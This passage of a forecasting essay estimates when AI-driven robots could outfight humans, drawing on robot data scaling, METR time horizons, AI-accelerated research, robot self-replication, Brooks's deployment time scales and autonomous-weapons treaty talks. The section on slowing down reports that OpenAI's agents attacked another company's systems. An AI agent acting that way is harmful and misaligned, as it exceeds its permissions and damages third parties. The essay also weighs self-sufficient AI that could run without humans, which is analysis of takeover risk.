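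Half a million hours is about 57 years of experience, while OpenAI Five spent 45,000 years playing Dota 2. The comparison is rough because a program should learn more from an hour of a person folding clothes than from an hour of a beginner program wandering around a map. At 10,000 hours a week, the dataset would take almost a year to double and almost two more to double again. The company says collection is accelerating, which it would have to do for the dataset to keep doubling at a steady rate.

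More data does seem to help. Generalist AI trained models on different amounts of it, gave each some further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement in recordings they had not seen. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of data, L is the error, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, a doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. If α were 0.5, halving it would take only four times as much. So even if performance improves predictably with data, training a good robot could take either a manageable amount of data or an impractically large one.

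Generalist AI also found that more data raised success rates on real robots, which is better evidence than prediction error. The best models succeeded up to 99% of the time on certain tasks, after more than 550 hours of recordings of those tasks. But the company sells this technology and measured the results itself, and packing food doesn't involve an opponent. According to The Robot Report, the company admitted that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use. Comparable recordings of skilled people fighting robots are scarce.

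### Do physical skills improve as fast?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the most direct comparison of software with a physical skill. METR found that time horizons in programming, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while those for Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months. METR gives no trend for robots, so driving is the skill closest to fighting in the comparison.

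A difference in doubling time becomes enormous over twenty years. METR (2026) estimated that AI's time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would double 34 times in twenty years and grow by a factor of about 20 billion. A skill that doubled every 20 months would double 12 times and grow by a factor of about 4,000. A forecast that applies the software rate to robots could therefore be far too high if robots improve more slowly.

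The driving figure has its own problems. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla owners, who may turn the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

It is also unclear what a time horizon would mean in combat. A boxing round lasts three minutes, but it isn't easier than an hour of driving. METR found a similar problem with questions about videos, where the length of the video was a poor predictor of how hard the question was. The trends are good evidence that progress differs between skills, but we can't use them to predict when a robot could become a boxing champion.

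### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument that progress will speed up is that AI will take over more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from people writing all the code to agents that can write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but an increase this large is still some evidence that AI is speeding it up.

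Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the last quantity at 6.5, measuring AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

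The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower still.

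This is some evidence against an acceleration in 2026, but not much evidence about 2036. The gain per point has probably been rising, since early language models hardly helped researchers. In METR (2026), two of the paper's researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other models' forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace, but also that computing doubles every six months and that research becomes ten times as fast as AI goes from automating coding to surpassing the best human scientists. In that model, AI covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in three. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that rapid progress doesn't prove that research has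 become self-amplifying, because research can also speed up without doing so.

Even a real acceleration might not reach fighting robots quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to come first in tasks that a computer can check by itself, such as software, games and mathematics. Simulated dogfights also fit that description. AI researchers could also write better simulators, which would help robots, but someone would still have to check the simulators against real machines.

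### Robots that build robots

Forethought expects physical progress to accelerate too, though later and more slowly than software progress. In the "industrial explosion" it describes, AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the factories and build more robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year, while the most recent doubling took six years.

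One of Forethought's calculations assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works as well as a person. Working day and night, and more productively than the average labourer, it might earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which lengthens the time for the number of robots to double to between one and two years. Savings on human staff shorten it to about a year. These are rough guesses, but Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

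Large numbers of robots would remove one obstacle to learning from real fights. A million robots could get 45,000 years of practice in about 16 days, if their owners let them fight each other. But the explosion can't do much to bring forward the first robot that beats a boxer, because it starts only when robots can do physical work about as well as people, and by then a robot could probably fight fairly well too. The explosion matters more for war, where the number of robots affects the outcome.

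In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon such a robot economy could exist. They discuss "self-sufficient" AI, which could keep its power plants, mines and chip factories running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

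Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their AI or their hardware. Cotra thinks the AI is the bigger problem, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks today's robot hands are far worse than human ones. He also doubts that robots will soon be durable and cheap to repair, and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

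Lee's doubts matter less here than one might think from his numbers, because self-sufficiency is a much harder goal than winning fights. A robot whose elbow wears out after a week would be useless in a mine, but it could still win twenty boxing matches. His objection about hands does apply to wrestling, as does the one about repairs to an army, which has to keep thousands of machines working in mud.

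### Demonstration and deployment

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse the speeds of new research, hype, deployment at scale and changes to the whole economy. He estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread. He expects hardware to take longer, and reshaping an economy to take over 50 years. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake".

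In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks includes one of his own contributions among his examples. It took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and mobile robots. But he chose the examples himself, and not all hardware has been slow. Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches rose by 38% a year for eight years.

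If Brooks's time scales are right, AI could pass the tests for air combat and unarmed fights by 2046, because a few good machines would be enough and he gives 10 to 20 years for a laboratory demonstration. War as a whole needs large numbers of machines, along with factories, repair crews and officers who know how to use them. By his time scales, twenty years would be very fast for all of that.

He is also pessimistic about humanoids, predicting that their dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" and that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. Danger to people is a much less serious defect in a fighting robot than in a home robot. His prediction also ends ten years before the forecast does.

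### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also choose to slow down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September, the Associated Press reported a further pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. A two-week pause hardly changes a twenty-year forecast. Longer pauses across the whole industry would matter more, but they would mainly affect general models and wouldn't stop a robotics company from training a boxing robot.

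Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their group of experts was supposed to draft elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, including the countries developing these weapons. At the UN General Assembly in December 2024, 166 states voted for further talks, but Russia voted against them.

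No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. A new protocol to the Geneva convention would not take effect until six months after twenty states had accepted it, and it would bind only the states that joined.

A ban might delay the use of autonomous weapons by many years without delaying the ability to build them. If a treaty required a person to approve every attack, a drone could still find a target, follow it and wait for permission, and removing that last step might take only a small change to its software. Armies could also keep testing the drone against human opponents in exercises, unless the treaty banned that too. A ban on testing would slow the technology more, because engineers would lose the data from those exercises, but other countries would find it hard to check.

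### What a change of pace does to the date

The table assumes that, at the past pace, AI would be able to outfight humans in twenty years. It shows when that would happen if the pace halved or doubled and then stayed constant.

| When the pace changes | Arrival at half the pace | Arrival at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2066 | 2036 |
| 2030 | 2062 | 2038 |
| 2036 | 2056 | 2041 |

Halving the pace moves the arrival date much further than doubling it does. If the pace were equally likely to halve or double in 2026, the average arrival date would be 2051, five years later than the forecast. Someone unsure about the pace should therefore allow for a long delay, even if they think an acceleration is just as likely.

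Progress in software and hardware may also change pace in opposite directions. Suppose a robot boxer needs twenty years of progress in each, and both proceed at the same time. If the pace doubles for software and halves for hardware, the software will be ready in 2036 and the body in 2066. Faster software progress wouldn't bring the date forward, because the boxer needs both. Slow hardware progress would delay an AI fighter pilot less, because air forces already have aircraft that software can fly.
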